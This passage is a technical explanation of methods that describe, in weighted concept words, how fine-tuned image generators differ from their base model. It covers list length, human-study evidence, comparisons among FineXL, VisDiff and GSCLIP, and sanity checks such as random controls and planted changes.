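COMP's rule would also be risky for a shift vector. Suppose "watercolour" is already on the list and has a cosine of 0.6 with "pastel" and zero with "grainy". "Pastel" matches the residual with a value of 0.10, and "grainy" with 0.20. With λ = 0.3, "pastel" scores 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28 and "grainy" scores 0.20, so COMP adds "pastel". But "grainy" would explain about two and a half times as much after the weights are refitted. A personalized model can become both grainier and more like watercolour, and the illustrator wants to know about both changes.

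The rule makes more sense when a change has a single theme. Gentile and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP itself on photographs of flowers and used COMP to describe the main directions in which its weights had changed. The descriptions included "alpine flowers" and "oriental photinia", and a language model judged most of the directions relevant to the training subject. For a mixed change of style, choosing concepts by fit and then listing related words together is safer.

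### How many concepts reproduce the effect

A list can leave a large residual and still contain most of what matters for a particular use. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) found this in LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about images. They averaged its internal activations over images of one class, such as chickens, and subtracted the average for another class. The resulting class-difference vector is built much like a shift vector. Adding it to the activations for a picture makes the model describe the picture as if it showed the other class. In one example, a chicken standing on leaves became a roast chicken on a bed of herbs and then, with more steering, a pizza.

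They rewrote these vectors as sums of features from a sparse autoencoder with about 32,000 features. A close approximation needed up to 100 features, but about 20 were enough to change the model's answers almost as well as the full vector. Features with positive weights matched the class the vector added, and those with negative weights matched the class it removed.

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for coherence and for how far they had moved towards the new class. Unlike Gentile and colleagues, Rajaram and colleagues checked their AI judge against people. Human raters chose the more coherent of two answers, or the class that an answer described best, and their choices correlated strongly with the judge's scores. The raters judged the model's answers, not the lists of features. The result supports short lists as summaries of an effect but doesn't show that anyone could use 20 features to predict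 that effect.

The number of concepts needed for a given fit also depends on the encoder. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* reports that the cosine between original and reconstructed image embeddings rose steadily with the number of learned concepts. With the same number of concepts, the fit was worse for a 768-dimensional version of CLIP than for a 512-dimensional one. If the illustrator switches to a larger encoder, she should expect the same number of concepts to leave a larger residual for the same pictures.

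The same study used 50 concepts in its applications. On a test of recognizing birds against misleading backgrounds, replacing the original embeddings with reconstructed ones raised average accuracy from 84.8% to 85.5%. Accuracy fell from 6.2% to 3.8% on photographs from wildlife cameras, and from 81.2% to 78.1% on a dataset of celebrity faces. The 50 concepts were the whole dictionary, shared by all the images, so the number isn't a recommended length for one explanation.

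The study also proves a lower bound on the error that remains when the vocabulary is missing concepts. If every combination of the available words is at least a distance δ from the true concepts, the error is at least δ times a number that measures how strongly the least-used true concept varies in the data.

Adding concepts to an explanation doesn't always make it describe the model better, and can make it worse even for a reader willing to read a long list. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) compared methods that discover concepts in image classifiers. As the number of concepts grew, four of the methods improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. Two others improved until they levelled off, which gave a natural place to stop. For explanations of text classifiers, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept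 Discovery* (2025) reports that classification accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 50 concepts, but that beyond 20 the concepts became less meaningful and harder to tell apart.

### How many concepts people can use

The most direct evidence comes from a study of 125 people recruited online, reported in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The explanations were weighted sums of named concepts, like FineXL's, but they explained how a model classified scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts an image contained, then guessed which of four classes the model had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example images from each class instead of concepts.

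| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognized | Model's answer guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

People took more time on longer lists and recognized a smaller share of the concepts in them. With about 31 people per group, the drop in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is roughly twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The differences in how well people guessed the model's answer are far too small to distinguish from chance.

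The participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often each one predicted the model's output correctly. Sixteen was the most popular, with 33% of the votes, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%. Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should contain no more than 32 concepts. That limit is based mainly on these preferences, since the recognition task didn't go beyond 32.

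Later work has treated these numbers as firmer than they are. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes 32 as a strict limit and eight as the best number for accuracy, and reports that most of its own explanations have eight concepts or fewer. Eight is a sensible target because it saves time and people recognize more of the concepts, but the earlier study gives little reason to think that it makes their conclusions more accurate.

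The illustrator's task is also easier than the one in the study, because she doesn't have to look for every concept in every picture. She could probably manage more than eight concepts for a single model. But she is comparing forty models, and even eight concepts for each would make a table of 320 weights.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found a similar pattern with a different kind of explanation, sets of if-then rules. Longer explanations slowed people down and lowered their satisfaction, but had much less effect on accuracy. Defining a new term for a recurring combination of conditions also slowed people down, although *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes the hypothesis that such terms would save time by replacing long clauses. The illustrator should therefore be cautious about shortening a list by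 inventing a label such as "storybook texture" for six related words. A familiar word that covers most of the group, such as "grainy", is likely to work better.

The concepts on a short list also have to be correct. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, showed 50 people the concepts that various models had used to classify images and asked whether they thought each classification was correct. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with the share of its listed concepts that were present in the image (0.94), and less with the shortness of its lists (0.63). Shortness had no detectable effect once they controlled for Clarity, their combined measure of shortness, correct concepts and classification accuracy.

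That last result is weaker than it sounds, because Clarity already includes shortness. The correlations also seem to rest on only eight models, judging from their p-values, and trust isn't the same as understanding. Still, the study suggests that a list shouldn't be judged by its length alone. It also gives some support for trimming, since concepts that survived a stricter cut-off were generally more likely to be correct.

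No comparable study has tested lists of concepts for a shift between two image generators. Wang and Gao simulated the choice of a model by comparing computed weights with known levels of fine-tuning. ConSim uses language models in place of human readers, mainly as an inexpensive way to find which comparisons are worth testing with people. The illustrator could run a small test herself by asking a few colleagues to match lists of 5, 10 and 20 concepts to the right batches of images.

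### Choosing a model, correcting training data and auditing

The case for a short list is strong when choosing a model, because the illustrator wants to rule out most of the forty models quickly and then look at pictures from the rest. About eight concepts should be enough, provided they are the same eight for every model. If each model had its own top eight, a list without "grainy" could mean either that the pictures didn't become grainier or that they did but "grainy" ranked ninth.

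She can choose most of the shared concepts by matching pursuit across all forty models and reserve a place or two for qualities that matter to her book. "Frightening" belongs in the table even if its weight is near zero for most models, because a near-zero weight is what she hopes to see. Two more columns would give each model's largest change outside the eight shared concepts and the residual of its short list. A model with a residual of 0.7 might still suit the book, but she would have to judge it from its pictures.

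She can rank the models by their weights in the 19-concept fit, which gave a slightly more accurate ranking than fits with eight or nine concepts, and still keep the table short. The table can show only eight of the concepts, as long as she notes which fit the weights come from and gives the refitted residual for those eight.

Correcting training data calls for a longer list. Wang and Gao suggest that a model's publisher could use FineXL to find where the outputs differ from what was intended and adjust the training images. Suppose an artist trains a model on her watercolours and it also starts to add white borders. "Watercolour" will probably top the list, but she already knows about it, and the useful entries are further down. She can fit the intended concepts first, then list the concepts that best explain the remainder.

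Fifteen or twenty concepts seem reasonable here, each shown with the image pairs that changed most on that concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers would accept longer explanations than ordinary users would in return for accuracy, though they didn't test this. A wrong word also does more harm here, because the artist might remove good training images to correct a change that never happened. She should include only concepts that also appear when she fits a separate batch of prompts.

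Auditing needs the most complete list, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. A platform moderator may be looking for a model that produces violent images or the likeness of a real person. A list of the top eight concepts could omit something like the flames in 4% of the images, and its residual error would barely change.

The moderator doesn't have to read the complete list, however. Software can search it for prohibited subjects and their synonyms and pass on only the matches, with example images. It should also record the weight of each prohibited subject, even when that weight is small, because a missing entry could mean either that the method found no change or that nobody included the word among the candidates. The list can help to find problem models, but approving a model also requires a search of the individual images, because a rare change may be too weak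 to detect in an average.

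## Testing whether the explanation is right

A short list of concepts can fit the shift vector closely and still name the wrong changes. In the earlier example, "modern art" and "grainy" brought the residual below 0.2, even though the pictures had actually become more vivid and more abstract.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse autoencoder can fit data well without recovering the directions used to generate it. They built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each data point, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on it. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every direction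 was equally common, one type explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions, while another recovered 99.9%.

These figures don't apply directly to FineXL. An explained share of 71% corresponds to a relative residual of 0.54, which is a looser fit than FineXL's default, and 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions are packed far more tightly than a few hundred words in 512. But the residual alone didn't show which autoencoders had failed, and it won't show the illustrator whether her words are right.

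### How Wang and Gao tested FineXL

Wang and Gao had no benchmark with known weights for each concept, so they simulated the choice of a model in two ways.

The explanation errors given earlier came from the ranking test, which used each method to order ten versions of a model by how long they had been fine-tuned on one style. Wang and Gao assumed that more training steps meant a stronger change, at least until the model began to overfit.

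The mixture test used a generator fine-tuned on a blend of two styles and ordinary images from the base model. Each style could make up one of three shares of the training data, such as none, half or all. Because the two shares can't add up to more than the whole, six mixtures were possible. Each method had to identify which mixture had been used.

The two main rivals also describe differences between image sets in words. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced VisDiff, which captions samples from both sets, has a language model propose differences, and uses CLIP to measure how well each proposal separates the full sets. *GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) fills sentence templates with labels or with text from a small language model. From the CLIP embedding of each sentence, such as "a photo of a cat with grass", it subtracts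 the embedding of either the sentence's negation or a plain "a photo of a cat". It then measures every image along the resulting direction and ranks the sentences by a t-test between the two sets. The plain-sentence version uses nearly the same concept direction as FineXL, but it tests each direction separately instead of fitting a weighted sum.

| Method | Rank error: synthetic | Rank error: Style Transfer | Rank error: WikiArt | Mixtures right: synthetic | Mixtures right: Style Transfer | Mixtures right: WikiArt |
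|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineXL | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| VisDiff | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| GSCLIP | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 77.8% | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Asking GPT-4o for aspects and scores | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 72.2% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Chg2Cap (one pair of images) | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Diff Caption (one pair of images) | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 55.6% | 38.9% | 44.4% |
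| Random guessing | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

FineXL did best in every column. Wang and Gao describe the improvement in ranking as 56%, but that figure applies only to the synthetic images, where the ranking error fell from 1.6 to 0.7. Compared with the best alternative, the error fell by 24% on Style Transfer and 36% on WikiArt.

FineXL's advantage over VisDiff in ranking grows with the number of versions. With three versions, both have an error of 0.2. With five, eight and ten, FineXL's error is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and VisDiff's is 0.7, 1.3 and 1.6. Random ordering also does worse as the number of versions grows, so dividing each method's error by the random error gives a fairer comparison. FineXL's error stays at a fifth to a quarter of the random error, while VisDiff's rises from under a quarter to about half. VisDiff may therefore be good enough for telling a light change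 from a heavy one.

The mixture results are uncertain because the test appears to be small. All the percentages are consistent with 18 cases per dataset, so 94.4% would be 17 right and 77.8% would be 14. On WikiArt, FineXL got 16 right and VisDiff got 15. Over all three datasets, FineXL got 50 of 54 right and VisDiff got 45, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and Gao say that FineXL cut the estimation error by at least half, but on WikiArt mistakes fell only from three to two.

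The ranking results have broader support. Wang and Gao repeated the test with a generative adversarial network and a token-by-token image generator, and FineXL had the lowest error in all nine combinations of generator and dataset.

They also used the mustache edits described earlier, whose strength they controlled directly. At five increasing strengths, the weight for "mustache" was 0.04, 0.34, 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90. The order is right, but the last three weights are so close that a little sampling noise could change their order. In a ranking test on facial features, FineXL's error was 0.3, compared with 0.8 for GSCLIP and 0.9 for VisDiff.

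### Why a wrong word can pass the ranking test

Suppose more training moves the pictures further in the same direction, so that ten versions have shifts of length 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For a fixed list of words, least-squares weights are proportional to the shift. If the weights in the last version are 0.60 for "vivid" and 0.05 for an irrelevant word such as "nautical", they are 0.06 and 0.005 in the first. Ranking the ten versions by either word's weight therefore puts them all in the correct order.

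Noise makes the test somewhat more demanding. The sampling error of 0.009 in each weight, worked out earlier, would often swap neighbouring versions ranked by "nautical", whose weights are only 0.005 apart, but rarely those ranked by "vivid", whose weights are 0.06 apart. The test therefore penalizes words that barely match the shift, but not vague ones like "modern art" or wrong ones that happen to match well. Extra concepts do little harm as long as the main weight keeps growing, which may be why the explanation error was the same with 19 concepts as with 68.

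Ranking the versions by the length of the shift vector would be a useful baseline because it uses no words. In the noiseless example, this ranking would be perfect. Wang and Gao define the degree of personalization as the divergence between the two models' outputs, which is close to what the length measures, but they don't report how well the length ranks the versions. If it ranked them as well as FineXL does, the ranking test would provide no evidence that the words are right.

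The mixture test is harder to pass without suitable concepts, because you can't tell from the length of the shift which of two styles caused it. But two wrong words would still pass if one responded mainly to the first style and the other mainly to the second. For example, "tropical" and "cubist" might separate vivid pictures from abstract ones quite reliably.

The number of training steps is also an imperfect measure of how strongly a model has learned a style. If a model has nearly finished learning the style after 160 steps, the version with 200 steps may look no different, and the "true" order of the two is arbitrary. Longer training can add side effects, such as repeated poses from the training images, and a method that tracked those would rank the versions correctly for the wrong reason. Wang and Gao assume only that the change keeps growing, not necessarily evenly, which is reasonable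 early in training. In the mixture test, each style's share of the training data is likewise only a rough guide to how much of that style the pictures show.

### Scoring text against numbers

FineXL produces numbers, but Wang and Gao treated most competing methods as producing only text, so they had GPT-4o read each description and assign a score from 1 to 10. If a description had no word such as "slightly" or "very", the score could be arbitrary or the same for several versions. If tied versions share an average rank, a method that gives all ten versions the same score has an error of 2.5, so VisDiff's error of 2.5 on Style Transfer may mean that its text contained no information about degree.

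Yet both VisDiff and GSCLIP compute numbers internally. VisDiff scores each description by how often it ranks a random image from one set above one from the other, and GSCLIP computes a t-test. A fairer comparison would fix one description, such as "vivid colours", and rank all ten versions by its score. VisDiff's score would still stop rising once the two sets separate completely. GSCLIP's p-values depend on the number of images as well as the size of the change, so every version would need the same number of images.

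The scoring probably doesn't explain all of FineXL's lead. One baseline prompted GPT-4o directly for a list of aspects with scores, and its error on the synthetic images was still 2.2.

The evaluations of the rival methods, VisDiff and GSCLIP, measure whether the words are right, which FineXL's two main tests don't. VisDiff's benchmark has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For the 150 pairs collected from web searches, VisDiff's first answer scored 88% on easy differences, such as dogs and cats in a park, and 61% on hard ones, such as yoga and meditation in the mountains. GSCLIP's first answer named the label of one of the two sets in 30% of cases when there were an average of 66 candidates to choose from, and in 34% when there were an average of 14. The closest test Wang and Gao ran was a multiple-choice test of the proposed words, before FineXL selected any of them. Running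 FineXL on VisDiff's benchmark would show whether the concepts with the largest weights are the correct ones.

### Checks for a real list

The illustrator doesn't know the true changes in her forty models, but she can test for specific faults.

| Check | New images needed | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fit random directions and meaningless words | None | A fit that almost any words would give |
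| Compare the base model with itself | A second base batch | A list of changes when nothing changed |
| Shuffle the candidates | None | Words chosen because of their position |
| Use new prompts | A new batch from both models | Words that fit sampling noise |
| Use a new encoder | None | Words that depend on one encoder's quirks |
| Plant a known change | Edited copies of base images | Missing names, and weights that spread to the wrong concepts |
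| Prompt the base model with the list | One batch per list | Words that fit the embeddings but don't produce the change |

### Random directions and meaningless words

If FineXL's 33 concepts at its default threshold pointed in random directions, they would explain only 33/512 of the squared shift on average, or about 6%. But FineXL keeps only some candidates, and matching pursuit searches for the best ones, so a fair control has to include the same search. The table gives approximate results for 33 random directions in 512 dimensions.

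| How the 33 directions are chosen | Explained share | Relative residual |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 6% | 0.97 |
| The best 33 of 100 | 15% | 0.92 |
| The best 33 of 20,000 | About half | About 0.7 |

FineXL's 33 concepts explained 96% of the difference on the synthetic images, far more than random directions would. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, even a fit of 50% could be due to chance.

Korznikov and colleagues found the same effect inside a language model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 73,728 directions, then trained another whose directions stayed fixed at random values. With about 160 directions active at a time, the ordinary version explained 85% of the variance and the random one 58%. A third version, in which each direction could move a limited distance from its random start, explained 79%. Its directions weren't really random, though, because they only had to keep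 a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so training could determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length. The fully random version is the better control, and its reconstruction was clearly worse.

For the illustrator's own list, meaningless words are a fairer control than random directions, as they were for the residual floor. She can make up a few hundred strings such as "blorvish", or pick words with no visual meaning, such as "quarterly" and "notwithstanding". She then adds them to the prompts, computes their directions, and puts them through the same filter and search as her concepts. If 19 meaningless words leave a residual of 0.35 and her 19 concepts leave 0.28, most of the fit does not depend on what the words mean.

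Words proposed for other models are an even tougher control, because they describe real visual changes. For example, she can fit the shift of a watercolour model with the words that the vision-language model proposed for a pixel-art model. If they fit as well as the watercolour model's own list, that list doesn't capture what is distinctive about the watercolour model.

### Comparing the base model with itself

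Because its threshold is relative, FineXL returns concepts even when nothing has changed. The illustrator can see this by generating two batches from the base model with the same prompts but different noise. The true shift is zero, and the measured shift is only sampling noise. FineXL divides the residual by the length of that measured shift, so it runs as usual and returns a list of weighted words. The vision-language model may add to the problem by describing accidental differences between the pictures.

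VisDiff discards any description that fails a t-test at the 5% level. When Dunlap and colleagues shuffled two image sets together until they had the same distribution, VisDiff's accuracy fell to nearly zero, as it should. A 5% test still lets through about five of every hundred irrelevant words, so a long candidate list needs a stricter limit.

Repeating the comparison about ten times gives the illustrator a noise level for her weights. If the largest accidental weight is usually about 0.04, she shouldn't interpret a weight of 0.03 in a real comparison with the same number of images. She must use the original weights for this, before dividing them by the length of the shift.

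### Repeating the analysis

An easy check is to run FineXL with the candidates in 20 different orders and count how often each word appears in the final list. A word that appears in all 20 lists wasn't selected because of its position. If "vivid" appears in 11 lists and "vibrant" in the other nine, the pair is stable even though neither word is, so synonyms should be counted together. Matching pursuit doesn't need this check because its results don't depend on the order.

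To test for sampling noise, a researcher should generate a new batch of images from new prompts with similar subjects, have the vision-language model propose words again, and compare the two top-ten lists. Two random lists of ten from the same 100 candidates would share one word on average, so sharing seven is strong evidence that the list is stable.

*The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test of Conceptor, a method that describes what a generator has learned about a concept such as "nurse" as a weighted sum of 50 words. The researchers repeated the analysis with new training images and new starting values. On average, 80% of the top ten words stayed the same for concrete concepts and 72% for abstract ones. For all 50 words, the figures were 58% and 51%. The bottom of the illustrator's list will probably also change more than the top.

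An analyst can test whether the words depend on a peculiarity of CLIP by re-encoding the same pictures and prompts with ALIGN. She can then compare the signs and order of the weights, since their sizes may not be comparable between encoders. However, encoders trained on similar captioned images may share the same mistakes, so she should measure a concept directly where possible.

Dunlap and colleagues measured colour saturation to check VisDiff's finding that Stable Diffusion 2 produced more "vibrant and contrasting colors" than version 1. They found the difference using one collection of prompts and checked it on another. Average saturation rose slightly on both, from 110.45 to 112.61 (2%) on the first and from 93.49 to 97.96 (5%) on the second. FineXL later produced a similar description when Wang and Gao compared versions 2.1 and 1.4, but both methods use CLIP, so their agreement is weaker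 evidence than the saturation measurements.

A list of concepts can be stable and still be wrong. "Modern art" could come first with every set of prompts and every encoder, and the illustrator would not know that it stood for two changes.

### Planting a known change

To check the names, the illustrator needs a case where she knows the answer. She can take 100 base images, blur each one by the same amount, and treat the blurred copies as the output of a personalized model. The analysis should return "blurred" and little else. If it returns "blurred" at 0.30, "dreamy" at 0.10 and "pastel" at −0.08, the last two are errors, and weights of about 0.1 on a real list may also be side effects of a larger change.

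Editing software works for blur, saturation and grain, but for a concept like "frightening" she can have a generator make the change. For CompCon, Dunlap and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 planted differences this way. For each difference, a language model wrote 50 pairs of prompts that were identical except that one named an extra attribute, such as neon colours in a quiet lake scene. The same generator drew both versions. They also added 200 prompts with no planted difference, where the two images differed only in their random noise.

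Differences that affect only some prompts were much harder to find. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 a partial one, VisDiff's first answer scored 0.47 on average, and the best of its first five scored 0.62. CompCon's averages were 0.60 and 0.68. When the planted change was to venetian blinds, CompCon answered "striped window blinds" and VisDiff answered "wooden floor".

Planting a change by prompt makes the test easier for FineXL, because FineXL also builds its concept directions by adding words to prompts. The illustrator can make the test more realistic by wording the change differently, for example by asking for "fine crossed ink lines" and checking whether the list includes "cross-hatched". A short fine-tuning run on pictures with one known style would be better, but it takes more work.

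She can also plant a change on top of a real one. If she adds "fine crossed ink lines" to the personalized model's prompts only, the weight of "cross-hatched" should rise and the others should stay about the same. If "grainy" rises as well, the two concepts are hard to separate in CLIP's space. She can plant the change in 5%, 10% and 20% of the images to see how common it has to be before the list includes it. VisDiff worked fairly well on mixed sets. On 50 hard pairs, its first answer scored 63% with pure sets and 49% when 30% of the images in each set came from the other.

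### Recreating the change from its description

If the listed words describe the change, adding them to the base model's prompts should produce a similar change. The illustrator generates images from the base model with and without the words "vivid, abstract, grainy", computes the shift between the two sets, and measures the cosine similarity between this shift and the original one. As with concept directions built from images, the illustrator must compute the two shifts from different prompts and noise.

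The cosine needs something to compare it with, as in this invented example:

| Words added to the base model's prompts | Cosine with the original shift |
|---|---|
| "Vivid, abstract, grainy" | 0.81 |
| "Vivid, abstract" | 0.77 |
| "Vivid, grainy" | 0.60 |
| "A modern artistic style" | 0.62 |
| Three unrelated style words | 0.25 |

Here the full list does much better than the vague summary and the unrelated words. Leaving out "abstract" worsens the result much more than leaving out "grainy", so the evidence for "abstract" is stronger. This check compares images with images, unlike the original fit, so a mismatch between text and image directions can't make a wrong word look right or a right word look wrong. She should also compute the cosines with an encoder that wasn't used to choose the words.

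Chefer and colleagues judged Conceptor mainly by how closely its regenerated images matched the originals. In the prompt, they replaced the original concept with an artificial word whose embedding was a weighted sum of the embeddings of Conceptor's 50 chosen words. Over 188 concepts, the new images had an average CLIP similarity of 86.2 to the originals made from the same noise. The best alternative that produced readable text, a single caption from the captioning model BLIP-2, scored 78.7. In a separate comparison on professions, Conceptor scored 82.9 with ten words, 87.0 with 50 and 85.6 with 100.

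They also removed words one at a time, regenerated the image each time, and kept only the words whose removal changed it noticeably. This is better evidence that a word matters than its weight alone. For the concept "painter", 67 of 100 images depended on at least one famous artist's name. In one of them, removing "Monet" made the painting in the picture disappear.

A list of words can regenerate the images well even if some of the words don't have their ordinary meaning. Stable Diffusion drew a video-game character named Link when given "link" by itself, but in the description of a bridge the word added a solid span between the two sides. Chefer and colleagues also point out that many combinations of words can produce the same artificial word. The illustrator should therefore look at the pictures generated from each word alone as well as those from the whole list.

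Regeneration can be poor even when the words are right. The base model may be unable to draw the style, which may be why someone fine-tuned it. An ordinary prompt also can't express exactly that "vivid" has twice the weight of "grainy". If the cosine is low, she can try the same words in a more capable generator before rejecting them.

In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) combined tests of single components with random controls. They studied the average change in a language model's activations when its prompt includes instructions or worked examples. They split this vector into a part meant to favour all the permitted answers, such as "positive" and "negative", a part meant to favour the correct one, and a residual. Adding the first part alone changed how strongly the model preferred permitted answers to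 other words, but hardly affected which permitted answer it chose. Adding the second part changed that choice, but also affected the general preference for permitted answers.

They then searched for the weights on the two parts that gave the highest accuracy, leaving the residual unchanged. As a control, they split the vector along two random directions and ran the same search, with 42 trials each time. The random directions often improved accuracy too. The meaningful ones did clearly better when the vector came from instructions, but the difference was smaller when it came from worked examples. In a second control, they required the random directions to be perpendicular to the meaningful parts. This reduced the gains from random directions for worked examples, which Horiba and colleagues suggest may be because some of the unrestricted directions overlapped with the meaningful ones. Such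 overlaps are usually small in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the explanation remains uncertain.

Without these controls, the whole improvement would have looked like evidence for the two meaningful parts. The illustrator faces the same risk if she tries 20 versions of her prompt and reports the one with the highest cosine. She should also try 20 versions of the unrelated words, then compare the highest-scoring version of each on new prompts.

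### Choosing checks for forty models

The checks that need no new images take little enough compute to run on all forty models. Comparing the base model with itself and testing the planted changes use only base images, so she can do both once and apply the results to every model that shares the base, prompts and settings. She can save the remaining checks, new prompts and regeneration, for the four or five models she might use.

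If a list fails, the next step depends on how it failed. If the words change with new prompts, she needs more images. If the words stay the same but don't recreate the change in any generator, she should look for better ones, starting with the image pairs that moved furthest along the shift. If meaningless words fit almost as well, she should shorten the candidate list or discard the explanation and judge the model by its pictures.
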